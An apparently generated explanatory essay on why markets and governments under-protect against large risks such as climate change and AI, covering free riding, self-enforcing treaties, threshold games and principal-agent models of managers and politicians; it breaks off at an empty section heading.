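# Why markets and governments under-protect against large technological risks: collective-action and principal-agent failures in climate policy and AI

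## What collective-action and principal-agent problems are

Collective-action problems and principal-agent problems are two ways in which people can fail to get something that most of them want and could afford. Economists and political scientists use them to explain, among other things, why societies spend too little on protection against large technological risks, such as a warming climate, a reactor meltdown, an engineered pathogen or an AI system that its makers cannot control. Such protection benefits people whether or not they pay for it, so each may leave the cost to others, which is a collective-action problem. It also depends mostly on politicians, officials and managers, who may put their own careers and budgets ahead of what the public wants, which is a principal-agent problem. Either problem alone can leave a society unprotected.

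An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who had no part in deciding on it. Factory smoke is the usual case. An owner deciding whether to fit a filter counts the price of the filter and ignores the coughing downwind, and so fits fewer filters than the owner and the neighbours would choose if they had to decide together. Some benefits spill over so widely that they become public goods. A public good is one that nobody can keep others from enjoying and that one person's use does not diminish; street lighting and flood defences come close. (Sea fish don't qualify. Anyone can go after them, but a fish in one boat's net is gone for all the others.)

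Suppose ten households share an unpaved lane, and every £1 of gravel improves it by 20p for each of them. That £1 buys £2 of improvement in total, but the household that spends it gets only 20p back. If all ten put in £100, each gets £200 of improvement and comes out £100 ahead. A household that keeps its £100 while the other nine pay gets £180 of improvement for nothing. Each household therefore does better by not paying, and if they all act on this, the lane goes unrepaired even though everyone understands the situation. Enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it is called free riding. It leads to a collective-action problem, in which each party, acting in its own interest, helps to bring about a result that all of them like less than one they could reach together. Real neighbours do often mend their lanes, because they can talk, keep track of who has paid and hold grudges.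 The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that large groups find this much harder than small ones.

A principal-agent problem can arise between just two parties, an agent who acts and a principal on whose behalf the agent acts. "Agent" here means a person or an institution, not an AI system. For example, a couple buying a house might pay a surveyor to check for damp and bad wiring. They can't judge his work themselves, and he gets most of his customers through local property brokers, who don't send buyers to surveyors with a reputation for causing sales to fall through. Without lying, he can spend forty minutes in the house instead of three hours and write that he saw no obvious signs of damp. The agency loss is the gap between what the couple would want him to do and what he does.

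The two problems make each other worse. If forty buyers in a new block of flats would all benefit from one thorough survey, each has reason to wait for someone else to commission it. Monitoring an agent is likewise a public good for the agent's principals, and when there are millions of principals, as there are with voters, very few will do much monitoring.

### The chain from citizens to managers

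An accident at a chemical plant could poison a town. Citizens elect legislators, who pass a safety law and leave the details to a regulator, who sets standards and sends inspectors. The company's owners appoint managers through a board, and the managers decide what to spend on valves, alarms and night shifts. Citizens who want to be protected from a chlorine leak therefore depend on legislators, the regulator, and the company's owners, board and managers to act on that wish.

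Agency loss can occur at each handover. A legislator who faces an election in two years gets little credit for preventing an accident that would have happened in fifteen. A regulator may start to serve the industry it oversees, which is called regulatory capture, or may simply avoid effort and conflict, and legislators seldom have the time or expertise to notice. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit can put off maintenance that the owners, who may hold their shares for decades, would gladly have paid for. The step from regulator to company differs from the others because the company never agreed to serve the regulator. It answers to its owners, and it knows its own plant far better than any inspector does.

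Free riding happens among parties at the same level. Following safety policy takes a citizen whole evenings, and one informed vote will hardly ever change an election result. A shareholder with a tiny stake has the same reason not to read the safety report. A company that pays for better valves gives an advantage to rivals that don't, while the whole industry benefits from the good reputation that comes from having no accidents. States face the same problem when harm crosses borders, because a country that cuts its carbon emissions pays for the whole cut and shares the benefit with every other country. Within a country, a legislature can end free riding among companies by binding them all to one rule, but no legislature has that power over states.

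Limited liability can create an externality that is easily mistaken for a principal-agent problem. Shareholders can lose only what they put in, so a disaster that costs a hundred times what the company is worth hurts them no more than one that costs exactly what it is worth. A manager who skimps on protection against the larger disaster may therefore be serving the owners' interests. Closer supervision of managers by owners would not reduce the town's loss and might increase it.

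### Why large risks make both problems worse

Some harms would affect every country and every later generation. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the extreme case, existential risks, which could wipe humanity out or permanently ruin its prospects. Reducing them is a global public good, because the benefit can't be limited to the countries that pay for it. Bostrom added that the spread across generations is a worse problem than the spread across countries. Even a world government, which would have no other state to free ride on, would capture only the benefit to people now alive. Most of those who stand to gain don't exist yet, so they can't pay, vote or sue. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed, concluded that individual nations will tend to underinvest in reducing such risks. It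 also warned that low annual odds accumulate. A danger with a one-in-a-thousand chance of striking each year has nearly a one-in-ten chance of striking within a century.

A country that counts only its own losses will underinvest in preventing a global catastrophe, but it still has reason to spend something. In *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner estimated the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. He counted 12 billion lives, half of them in future generations, and valued each at only $50,000, compared with the $7 million that the US government used for health regulations. A one-in-a-million chance of that loss each year amounts to an expected loss of $600 million a year. A country that would bear a twentieth of it has a purely selfish reason to spend up to $30 million a year on removing the danger. Posner deliberately chose a low value per life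 to show that the case for precaution holds even then. Jonathan Wiener (2005), a law professor at Duke University, went through the calculation in a review for the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management* and thought that Posner had understated the case.

So free riding alone predicts a shortfall, in this case by a factor of twenty. If countries spend almost nothing on a risk of this size, there must be another cause as well.

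Wiener calls the neglect of rare catastrophes the "tragedy of the uncommons". The phrase plays on the tragedy of the commons, the ecologist Garrett Hardin's name for the ruin of a shared pasture or fishery by users who each take a little too much. Shrinking catches and rising prices give warning that a commons is being depleted, and Wiener pointed out that markets and communities have often responded in time, through monitoring, sanctions and tradable quotas. A rare catastrophe may give no warning and may leave nobody able to learn from it. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, named three sources of neglect. People judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, so they pay little attention to a danger without examples (the "unavailability heuristic"). Their concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims ("mass numbing"). And the threat of punishment works badly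 ("underdeterrence"), since courts can't collect damages beyond what the culprit owns, and can't sit at all if the catastrophe destroys them. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, similarly thought existing institutions were poorly designed for events of which society has so little experience. They proposed a two-tier system of liability, with regulators monitoring companies' finances more and directing their operations less.

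People sometimes exaggerate rare, dreaded risks and pay little attention to routine ones, according to research by Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and others that Wiener cited. Nuclear power is an example. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, compares the roughly 4,000 early cancer deaths that scientists project from the 1986 Chernobyl accident with an estimated 13,200 deaths from coal-fired power in the United States in 2010 alone. Wiener's 2016 article explains this pattern by suggesting that the public worries more than experts do when people have experienced a striking disaster, and less when nobody has. If so, neglect depends more on whether people can picture a catastrophe than on how rare it is.

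Engineers sometimes have evidence to learn from even when catastrophes are rare. The same *UCLA Law Review* article counts nuclear power and civil aviation among the successes of risk management. Their operators build in several layers of protection, work from a limited number of sites or standard designs, and study the small failures that come long before a large one. Dread also helped, because it made clear to everyone that somebody had to be in control. Engineers can learn much more from a technology that has many small accidents and a few big ones than from one whose first serious accident is also its worst.

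If experts are the ones who worry about unprecedented dangers, delegating to them might help, because an agent who knows more than the principal might protect the principal better than the principal would have asked. But the experts have to be believed, and *Cassandra's Curse* (Colo, 2022) gives a reason why they may not be. In its model, several parties contribute to a shared harm, and an expert who cares only about everyone's welfare tells them how bad it will be. They can't verify what the expert says. The intuition is that the expert has a motive to exaggerate, since each contributor disregards the damage to the others, and the contributors discount the warning because they know this. When there are many contributors or the damage is mild, no information gets through in equilibrium, and everyone acts on what they believed beforehand. Free riding therefore undermines expert advice as well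 as efforts to limit the harm, even though nobody in the model has bad intentions.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that the benefits of an innovation are usually concrete and immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to be unanticipated, diffuse, delayed and collective. The people who benefit know who they are, and they can hire lobbyists, fund campaigns and employ most of those who understand the technology. The article also recounts an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters about fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how much fishing the stock can stand. Those who profit from the catch press for the optimistic end of the range of estimates. Political pressure settles the uncertainty in their favour, so genuine doubt among scientists is enough to lead to overfishing.

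In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what he called the dilemma of control. Early in the life of a technology, people can still change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, change is slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the motor car. In 1908 a government could have altered the design and use of cars with little trouble, but nobody could have foreseen the smog or the lead in the petrol. By the time everyone could see both, decades later, roads, suburbs, jobs and other technologies all depended on the car. A successful technology becomes hard to change partly for physical reasons and partly because it creates political interests that will defend it.

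Collingridge's advice was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, so that people find mistakes quickly and undo them cheaply. Croy objected that being able to change course costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend on it. A planner in 1908 who could not foresee smog could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. If prediction is as hopeless as Collingridge thought, his remedy gives no guidance. Croy argued that people can predict to some degree for most technologies, and improve with experience, which makes the dilemma less severe than Collingridge said. The record since 1980 mostly supports Croy. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a new machine often causes harm through an old mechanism, such as combustion fumes or toxic waste, which regulators already understand. Regulators still usually act late. Millions of dirty cars were on the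 road before anyone cleaned them up, and the article concedes that catching up later counts as success only if the environment can withstand the harm done in the meantime.

The idea of correctable decisions is still in use. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper whose subtitle includes both climate and AI, recommends rules with scheduled reviews as the default for technologies that keep changing and that regulators initially know little about. For extreme tail risks, it instead recommends that regulators specify the risks and work through scenarios beforehand. That seems right, because a review after the event would be of no use for the kind of event Wiener has in mind.

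### Two questions for the evidence

Climate change is a convenient test of these theories because carbon dioxide and its sources are well known, so whatever has held governments back for decades is more likely to lie in their incentives than in their science. The theories point to different incentives. If the main problem is free riding among states, we would expect countries to hold back while others do and act when others commit. If the main problem is delegation, we would expect policy to follow the winners and losers at home, and to fall short of what voters want regardless of what other countries do. It is also possible that voters don't much want to pay for climate policy and politicians represent them accurately, which would fit neither theory. Some scholars reject the starting point. In *Beyond the tragedy of the commons*, Patt objects that the commons story rests on assumptions about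 facts and values, and that it is a bad guide to decisions where those assumptions fail.

"Too little protection" also needs a standard, or every disappointment will count as a failure. Wiener's standard is whether preventing the expected harm justifies a measure's cost and any new risks it creates. If a carbon tax pushed countries towards a more dangerous source of energy, that added danger would count against the tax. The standard is hard to apply to very unlikely catastrophes, because the number of imaginable ones grows without limit as the probabilities considered get smaller, and no government can protect against them all.

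The incentives in AI development look similar to those in climate change, with large private gains and possible harms that would fall on people everywhere. The risks of AI are less well understood. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities among the things that societies manage badly, and AI fits that description. But billions of people burn fuel, while only a few companies in a few countries train the most capable models. Under Colo's model, a small group should be easier to warn than a large one, and under Olson's theory it should cooperate more easily. However, those companies are direct rivals, and each has far more to gain from pressing ahead than a motorist has from another tank of petrol.

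## Theory of free riding among states and firms

Many political scientists of the 1950s assumed that people with a common interest would organise to pursue it. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that self-interest gives each of them a reason to leave the organising to others. A farmer who would gain from a price-support law has a reason to let other farmers pay the lobby's subscriptions, just as a household on an unpaved lane has a reason to let its neighbours pay for gravel.

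Olson argued that a farmer who sees what would happen if everybody stopped paying still has no reason to pay, because in a large group nobody notices one missing subscription and so nobody else stops paying because of it. Olson's best evidence is that no major state in modern history has funded itself by voluntary contributions rather than taxes, even though states can draw on patriotism, ideology and an obvious need for courts and police. He also cited a bank where the committees that took action averaged 6.5 members and the rest averaged 14, which fits his theory but would fit several others too.

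Small groups can do better because one member may gain enough from a public good to pay for all of it. Let V be the good's value to the whole group, C its cost, and F the fraction of the value that goes to one member. That member gains by paying the full cost if F is greater than C/V. If a flood wall costs £1 million and saves a town £20 million, a factory that would suffer more than a twentieth of the damage will build the wall alone. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". In an "intermediate" group, no member would pay for everything, but members notice whether others contribute, and the group may or may not provide the good. A "latent" group is so large that nobody notices whether any one member contributes.

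Even a privileged group gets too little protection. The factory raises the wall until another centimetre would cost more than it saves the factory, ignoring what that centimetre would save the houses. The householders add nothing because they already have a wall. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it might explain why large countries pay a disproportionate share of the cost of NATO and the United Nations.

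Olson gave three reasons why larger groups do worse: each member gets a smaller fraction of the benefit, a few members are less likely to gain enough to act for the rest, and organising costs more. But a smaller fraction doesn't always weaken a member's reason to act. Suppose a factory would save enough money from a wall protecting its town to build the wall alone. If the town doubles in size, the factory's fraction of the total benefit falls, but it saves as much as before and will still build the wall, provided the wall costs no more. Olson conceded this in a footnote but dismissed it as empirically trivial. It seems less trivial among states, which differ enormously in size, because adding a hundred small countries doesn't reduce a large country's reasons to protect itself.

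Olson argued that a latent group will act only if something other than the public good leads its members to contribute. He called this a selective incentive, meaning a punishment for those who don't contribute or a reward only for those who do. The threat of prison for not paying taxes is a punishment. A farmers' association offers a reward if it sells cheap insurance only to members and spends part of the proceeds on lobbying. Olson concluded that the power of large lobbies is mostly a by-product of services like these.

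Firms in a competitive industry face the same problem with prices. They all want a high price, but that requires some firms to produce less, and each would prefer that others do it. Olson worked out when a firm will cut its output voluntarily, in the simple case where production costs nothing. A firm with a quarter of the market will do so if a 1 per cent cut in the industry's output raises the price by 4 per cent. In an industry of a thousand equal firms, the same cut would have to raise the price by 1,000 per cent before any one firm would reduce its output.

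Firms also differ from members of a lobby in wanting as few rivals as possible. A lobby's members welcome newcomers, who share the cost without reducing anyone else's benefit. A farmer who pays a lobby subscription therefore loses only that money, while a company that pays for safety also becomes less competitive.

### Groups that govern themselves

Compulsion and private rewards do not have to come from a government or a company. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who share and manage their own fisheries, forests and irrigation canals. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009), she reported that people in experiments take less from a shared resource, and earn more in total, once they can talk to one another. Standard game theory predicts that non-binding talk makes no difference. Large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the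 world also gave her reason to doubt that governments always look after such resources better than their users do.

*Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, a table in the journal *Ecology and Society*, lists features that lasting arrangements tend to share. The first is clear boundaries around the resource and the group entitled to use it. The rules suit local conditions and relate what people take to what they put in, and most of those affected have a say in changing them. Monitors check the state of the resource and how users behave.

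Agreeing to cooperate seems to be easier than arranging to enforce the agreement. *Learning from regulatory failure* describes an experiment in which 96 per cent of groups sharing a pool of resources agreed on a plan to conserve it, but only about a third set up penalties for breaking the plan. The median group with penalties ended up with 397.5 tokens, compared with 357.7 for the median group without them. The groups chose whether to have penalties, so differences between their members may explain some of the gap.

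Ostrom's findings about villages correct Olson's theory more than they refute it. A farmer who takes more than his share of water may face a fine or lose his turn at the canal, and both penalties are selective incentives in Olson's sense. But his theory doesn't explain why villagers watch and punish each other, since that is also a public good.

Countries can copy some of the methods villages use to manage irrigation, since they write their own treaties and can inspect one another's emissions. But nobody can exclude a country from the benefits of a stable climate the way a village can cut off a farmer's water by closing a sluice gate.

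### Ten countries and one atmosphere

Suppose ten identical countries each choose how much pollution to abate. Abating q units costs a country q²/2, and each unit any country abates is worth 1 to each of the ten. A country's payoff is therefore total abatement minus q²/2. For a country already abating q units, a little more abatement costs about q per unit.

Suppose ten countries each gain 1 from every unit of abatement, whichever country does it, and abating q units costs a country q²/2. A country acting alone abates 1 unit, because any more would cost it more than the 1 it gains. If all ten do this, total abatement is 10 and each country nets 9.5, a benefit of 10 minus a cost of 0.5. If they decide together, they value each unit at 10, its total benefit to all of them, and each abates 10 units. Total abatement is then 100, and each country nets 50 after a cost of 50.

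If one country drops back to 1 while the others stay at 10, total abatement falls only from 100 to 91, but that country's own cost falls from 50 to 0.5. It nets 90.5, and the other nine net 41 each. Dropping back benefits the country whatever the others do, because a unit of abatement is always worth 1 to it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player always does better by defecting, though all of them prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. The group is privileged by Olson's definition, since each country abates a little without prompting, but when each acts alone the group gets only a tenth of the abatement it would choose collectively.

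No legislature can hold countries to a joint plan, and courts can do little to enforce one. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, notes in a paper on environmental treaties that an injured country can take an offender to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can make the offender defend itself there or accept a penalty. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

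The economist Scott Barrett worked out how large such a treaty can be, and the FAO paper applies his model to a ten-country case with the same structure as this one. If the treaty has k members, a unit of abatement is worth k to them jointly, so each member abates k units, while each outsider abates 1. When a member leaves, each remaining member abates one unit less because they count the benefit to one fewer country.

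The leaver compares what it saves with what it loses:

- It reduces its own abatement from k to 1, which saves it (k² − 1)/2, or (k − 1)(k + 1)/2.
- Total abatement falls by the leaver's own k − 1 units, and by another k − 1 units because each remaining member cuts back by one. That costs the leaver 2(k − 1).

Dividing both by k − 1 shows that leaving pays if (k + 1)/2 is greater than 2, which is to say if k is greater than 3. In a treaty of four, a leaver saves 7.5 and loses 6. In a treaty of three it saves 4 and loses 4, so it may as well stay. Nor does anyone want to become the fourth member, since an outsider nets 15.5 next to a treaty of three and would net 14 inside a treaty of four. (Two members would also be stable, strictly speaking, because a third country gets 11.5 whether it joins or not. The usual convention is that it joins.)

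The largest self-enforcing agreement therefore has three members, who net 11.5 each, while the seven outsiders net 15.5 each. The agreement raises total abatement from 10 to 16 units, but the optimal total is 100. The size of the agreement doesn't depend on the number of countries, so a hundred such countries would also get a treaty of three. All hundred together would abate 106 units, when the optimal total would be 10,000.

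Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded more generally that when many countries share a resource, treaties can do little to improve on what those countries would do anyway. The figure of three depends on the shape of costs and benefits. With other shapes that the FAO paper lists, the stable treaty can have anything from no members to all of them, but when there are many countries, nearly all sign only if cooperation would achieve little more than acting alone. Members can deter a country from leaving only by threatening to abate somewhat less, which hardly hurts that country when there are many others. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the same theory to infectious disease, adds that a coalition also harms itself by carrying out the threat.

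This result assumes that countries are identical, so it doesn't explain how three of them come to join when all would rather be outside. The FAO paper notes that this is easier to explain if some countries gain more from joining than others, though several different treaties may then be stable. The result also assumes that members always do what is best for the membership as a whole, keep their promises for as long as they belong, and cannot pay outsiders to join or restrict trade with those that don't, as the parties to some real treaties have done. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, dropped the assumption that members keep their promises and argued that a climate treaty must enforce compliance as well as participation. Given these assumptions, the exact number of members is not a reliable forecast. The more credible prediction is that a treaty signed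 by nearly everyone will require little more than its members would have done anyway.

### Why repetition helps less than it seems to

Repetition is the usual answer to the prisoner's dilemma, and countries meet again every year. Suppose all ten countries abate 10, and agree that if any country abates less, they will all abate only 1 from then on. A country that cheats gains 40.5 in the first year (90.5 instead of 50) and loses 40.5 in every later year (9.5 instead of 50). Cheating therefore benefits only a very impatient country, one that cares more about this year than about all later years combined. This result holds for any number of countries.

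The threat to punish a cheat forever is weak because each of the other nine countries would also lose 40.5 a year by carrying it out. They would all do better to forgive the cheat and start again, and a country that expects forgiveness has little to fear. Game theorists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if the players would never all prefer to call off the punishment when the time came. A second model in Barrett's 1994 article adds this requirement to an endlessly repeated game and leads to the same pessimistic result for large numbers of countries.

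The most important difference between an irrigation canal and the atmosphere may be that canal users can punish one farmer without hurting themselves. Closing that farmer's gate leaves more water for everyone else, so the neighbours have no reason to relent.

### Three games that call for different remedies

Some shared dangers are assurance games, also called stag hunts, rather than prisoner's dilemmas. In an assurance game, each player wants to cooperate if the others will and to defect if they won't. The ten-country example becomes an assurance game if protection depends only on the country that does least, and each unit of that country's effort is worth 10 to every country. If all ten provide 10 units, each nets 50, as before. A country that drops to 1 unit now reduces everyone's protection to that level and nets 9.5.

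Adding a catastrophe threshold to the original example changes the game again. A disaster now reduces every country's payoff by 20 unless total abatement reaches 50, which the countries can achieve by abating 5 units each. The table compares the payoffs. Cooperating means abating 10 in the first two rows, 5 in the third and 5.5 in the fourth, while defecting means abating 1 in every row.

| Game | All cooperate | Lone defector gets | Lone cooperator gets | All defect |
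|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 50 | 90.5 | −31 | 9.5 |
| Assurance game | 50 | 9.5 | −40 | 9.5 |
| Threshold known to be 50 | 37.5 | 25.5 | −18.5 | −10.5 |
| Threshold somewhere from 45 to 55 | 39.9 | 41 | −20.6 | −10.5 |

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma requires enforcement. Reassurance doesn't help, because a country that is certain the others will cooperate still gains by defecting. A fine of more than 40.5 on any country that defected would hold the ten together, if someone could collect it. A treaty that takes effect only when all ten have signed would get its ten signatures, since each country prefers the 50 it gets when all cooperate to the 9.5 it gets when none do. But once the treaty was in force, each country would be tempted to cheat, and the other nine would be foolish to scrap it, since each could still net 41 by carrying on.

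In the assurance game, the same treaty works. No country wants to cheat if the other nine do their part, but a country that provides 10 units while the others provide 1 ends up with −40. Each country therefore needs to be confident that the others will comply. Public commitments and inspections can provide that confidence, and no one needs to collect fines.

If everybody knows where a threshold lies, countries only have to agree on who does what. A country that drops from 5 units to 1 gains 8 on balance but triggers a disaster in which it loses 20. If it lost less than 8 from the disaster, it would again do better by defecting. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, likewise found that treaties can easily coordinate countries when the threshold is certain and the benefit of avoiding it far exceeds the cost, but typically fail when the net benefit is lower. Even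 a successful treaty of this kind only gets countries to the threshold. In the example they stop at 50 units, though all of them would be better off at 100.

Barrett also found that uncertainty about the size of the loss does not change what countries do, but uncertainty about the threshold that triggers the catastrophe normally makes coordination collapse. In the example, if the loss is equally likely to be 10 or 30, a country that goes by averages still counts it as 20 and behaves as before. But suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 45 to 55. To be safe, the ten countries must abate 55 units in total, or 5.5 each. The last unit a country abates then costs it about 5.5 but is worth only 3, which is 2 for reducing the chance of disaster by a tenth plus the 1 that any unit is worth. The country therefore cuts back. The others reason in the same way, all ten end up abating 1 unit each,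 and the disaster is certain. The fourth row of the table has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

The agreement can hold if the range is narrower. If the threshold lies between 48 and 52, the last unit of abatement reduces the chance of disaster by a quarter. That unit is worth 6 to the country abating it and costs about 5.2, so the country keeps to its share. Barrett and Dannenberg derived a similar dividing line between success and failure, and people's behaviour in their laboratory tests was highly sensitive to uncertainty around it.

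The remedy when there is a threshold is therefore agreement on where it lies, and that agreement must be based on evidence. If negotiators pick a round number as the danger line, a country that slightly overshoots it has no particular reason to expect disaster.

The theory can't determine which of these games countries are playing. DeCanio and Fremstad (2013), in *Game Theory and Climate Diplomacy*, examined all 144 distinct games in which two players with two choices each have strict preferences, and judged that 25 could describe climate negotiations. These include the prisoner's dilemma, coordination games and chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but the worst outcome for both is that neither does. Which game applies depends as much on countries' preferences as on physics. *Earth stewardship* points out that if enough countries are conditional cooperators, which contribute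 when enough others do and stop when they stop, a problem that looks like a prisoner's dilemma in monetary terms is really a coordination problem.

### Total effort, best effort and weakest effort

The damage free riding does depends on how separate efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished public goods that depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, on the smallest effort, and on the largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the distinction with a city under siege, whose safety may depend on the total work the builders put into its wall, on the height of the wall at its lowest point, or, if there are several walls, on the height of the highest one. Hirshleifer showed that free riding does less damage when the good depends on the smallest effort than when it depends on the sum, and more when it depends on the largest.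 Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found this ordering in experiments.

Limiting climate change depends on the total effort of all parties. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so no single party's contribution is indispensable and each has an incentive to leave the effort to others. Varian found that when the parties are identical, the total effort they provide voluntarily stays the same as their number grows, while the total they should provide rises.

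Eradicating smallpox depended on the country that made the weakest effort. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* recounts that the last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and that the disease would have survived if officials there had failed to isolate the patient and vaccinate his contacts. Rich countries gained as well, because they could stop using a costly and somewhat dangerous vaccine. This is the assurance game again, and Varian found no shortfall in effort among identical parties that trust one another, however many there were. When the parties are unequal, the one with the least to gain relative to its cost sets the level for all, and a larger group is more likely to include a very reluctant or very poor member. For a weakest link like Somalia, whose government fell in 1991, money and doctors would do more good than penalties.

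Deflecting an asteroid takes one successful effort. The article in Resources argues confidently that some country would pay for it, since a single country would gain far more than the whole cost, which is Olson's condition for a privileged group. A review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* expresses more doubt, because leaders would rather leave the bill to another country that could also afford it. Both could be right. If only one country were capable, it would have a clear reason to act, but if five were, each would have a reason to wait for the others. The Resources article assumes 25 years' warning, which leaves countries time to wait but probably also time for one of them to give in and pay.

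The distinction also affects how courts should treat firms. Varian showed that where total effort counts, a court can get the right amount of care by charging all the losses from an accident to whichever party could have prevented it at the lowest cost. The others do nothing, which is efficient in his model. Where the weakest effort counts, everyone has to take care. Strict liability, which makes a party pay whether or not it was careless, generally doesn't achieve this, because a party that expects full compensation has no reason to take care itself. Varian's solution is a negligence rule, under which a party pays for the other's losses only if it falls below a standard of care set by the court.

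## Theory of delegation to politicians, regulators and managers

Models of free riding treat a country or a company as one person who weighs costs against benefits and acts. In practice, a country's protection depends on ministers and inspectors, and a company's on managers. These officials and managers do things that the people they serve can't see and know things that those people don't.

Hidden action is conduct the principal cannot observe, such as a plant manager skipping the yearly test of the pressure valves. Hidden information is something the agent knows and the principal doesn't, such as that the valves are corroded. An owner who could see everything would pay only for tests that were carried out, but one who sees only results has to judge the manager by them.

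An owner can learn very little from results about how well a manager guards against a rare disaster. Suppose a careful manager keeps the yearly chance of an explosion at 0.5 per cent and a careless one lets it rise to 1 per cent. The careful manager has a 95 per cent chance of going ten years without an explosion, and the careless one has a 90 per cent chance. A bonus for ten years without an explosion would therefore go to the careless manager almost as often as to the careful one. The owner could instead threaten a huge penalty for an explosion, but no manager could pay it.

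### Paying for speed when safety is hard to measure

Output is much easier to count than safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how to pay someone whose job includes both easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks. Take an engineer who will work 40 hours a week for a flat salary and doesn't mind how she divides them between speeding up production and checking for faults. If the owners ask her to spend 20 hours on each, she does. If they then add a bonus for output, only production work earns her extra pay. She may now work 50 hours, but she spends them all on production.

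In the model even a tiny bonus has this effect, because her hours are perfectly interchangeable. If the plant is worthless without some checking, the best contract is a flat salary, even though the owners can measure output and the engineer would respond strongly to a bonus. This result depends on her doing some work without a bonus, since an engineer who disliked every minute of the job would check nothing on a flat salary either.

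Usually, extra work on speed displaces only some of the checking. If the owners can measure speed work accurately, the best bonus for an hour of it is B₁ − sB₂, where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the owners of another hour of speed work and of checking, and s is the amount of checking the engineer drops for each extra hour of speed work. Suppose B₁ is $100 and B₂ is $300. If she drops 20 minutes of checking for each extra hour of speed work, the best bonus is zero. If she drops 30 minutes, the owners should charge her $50 an hour for speed work. But work on one task can also make another easier. An engineer who learns the machinery by speeding it up may find checking easier afterwards, in which case s is negative and the bonus should be more than $100.

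The way restaurant chains pay the people who run their restaurants fits the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that fast-food franchisees pay at most 10 per cent of sales in royalties and keep the rest, while managers of near-identical restaurants owned by the chain typically get no explicit reward for sales or profit. A franchisee owns the long-term value of the business and so has a reason to look after it, whereas a salaried manager on commission would have a reason to run it down. This evidence is about how companies write contracts, though, and we can't infer from it how much safety work a production bonus displaces in a chemical plant.

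The paper also recommends splitting the work so that one employee does the easily measured tasks for performance pay and another does the rest for a salary. A separate safety department follows this pattern, but it will achieve little unless its staff can stop production. Otherwise, a manager who oversees both departments, and who may have an output bonus himself, must resolve the conflict between safety and output.

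### Voters and politicians

Voters can reward a politician only with another term. *The Control of Politicians* (Barro, 1973) models an officeholder who spends more than the public wants, even though the public agrees completely on how much that is. He profits from overpaying contractors, who return part of the money as campaign contributions, lecture fees or the promise of a job. Voters can threaten to remove him, but if they are too strict, he does better by taking what he can in one term and leaving. Elections therefore control him only partly, and how well they do so depends on his salary, how much he can make beyond it and the time between elections.

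The threat of losing re-election cannot restrain a politician in a term that everyone knows is his last. Voters who foresee this won't elect him to that term, so he has nothing to lose in the term before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier term. Barro suggested that parties could solve this by offering well-behaved politicians another appointment after they leave office.

In Barro's model, voters can see what the politician does. *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn, 1986) assumes that they see only how well off they are, which is the product of the politician's effort and circumstances he doesn't control. The politician learns the circumstances before choosing his effort, and voters re-elect him if their welfare reaches a target.

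Suppose the target is 12. In good circumstances, rated 6, the politician can meet it with an effort of 2, and he does no more. In circumstances rated 4, he makes an effort of 3. In circumstances rated 1, he would need an effort of 12, and if that is more than the office is worth to him, he makes no effort and voters get nothing from him when circumstances are worst. A higher target makes him give up more often, while a lower one lets him do less when he does try.

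In Ferejohn's model, voters hold the incumbent to the same target every term. Gieczewski and Li (2024), in *Incumbent Performance and Electoral Control*, showed that this was a mistake in his solution, and that voters get more effort early on if the target becomes easier over time. Voters do better with this correction, but they still can't see what the politician does. They also lose most of their control if they each judge the government by how their own group has fared, because the incumbent can then play the groups off against one another. Ferejohn concluded that a divided electorate has to judge by some shared measure, such as the state of the whole economy.

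A politician seeking re-election gains little from preventing unlikely disasters. A disaster with a 1 per cent chance of striking each year has about a 4 per cent chance of striking within a four-year term (1 − 0.99⁴ is 0.039). A precaution that halves the yearly chance reduces this to about 2 per cent. Even if a disaster would certainly end his career, the precaution improves his chance of surviving the term by only about two percentage points. He will build a hospital instead if the same money spent on it would improve his chance of re-election by three points.

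Over forty years, the precaution would reduce the country's chance of a disaster from about 33 per cent to 18 per cent. But ten governments may hold office in that time, and each faces only a 4 per cent chance of a disaster during its term. If a term passes without one, voters cannot tell whether the government was careful or lucky.

All this assumes that voters reward only results. They could reward the precaution itself if they noticed it and understood its purpose, but only surveys and election studies can show whether they do. Ferejohn also assumed that all politicians have the same abilities and motives. If voters could identify candidates who care about preventing the disaster for its own sake, they would have less need to give politicians incentives.

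### Police patrols and fire alarms

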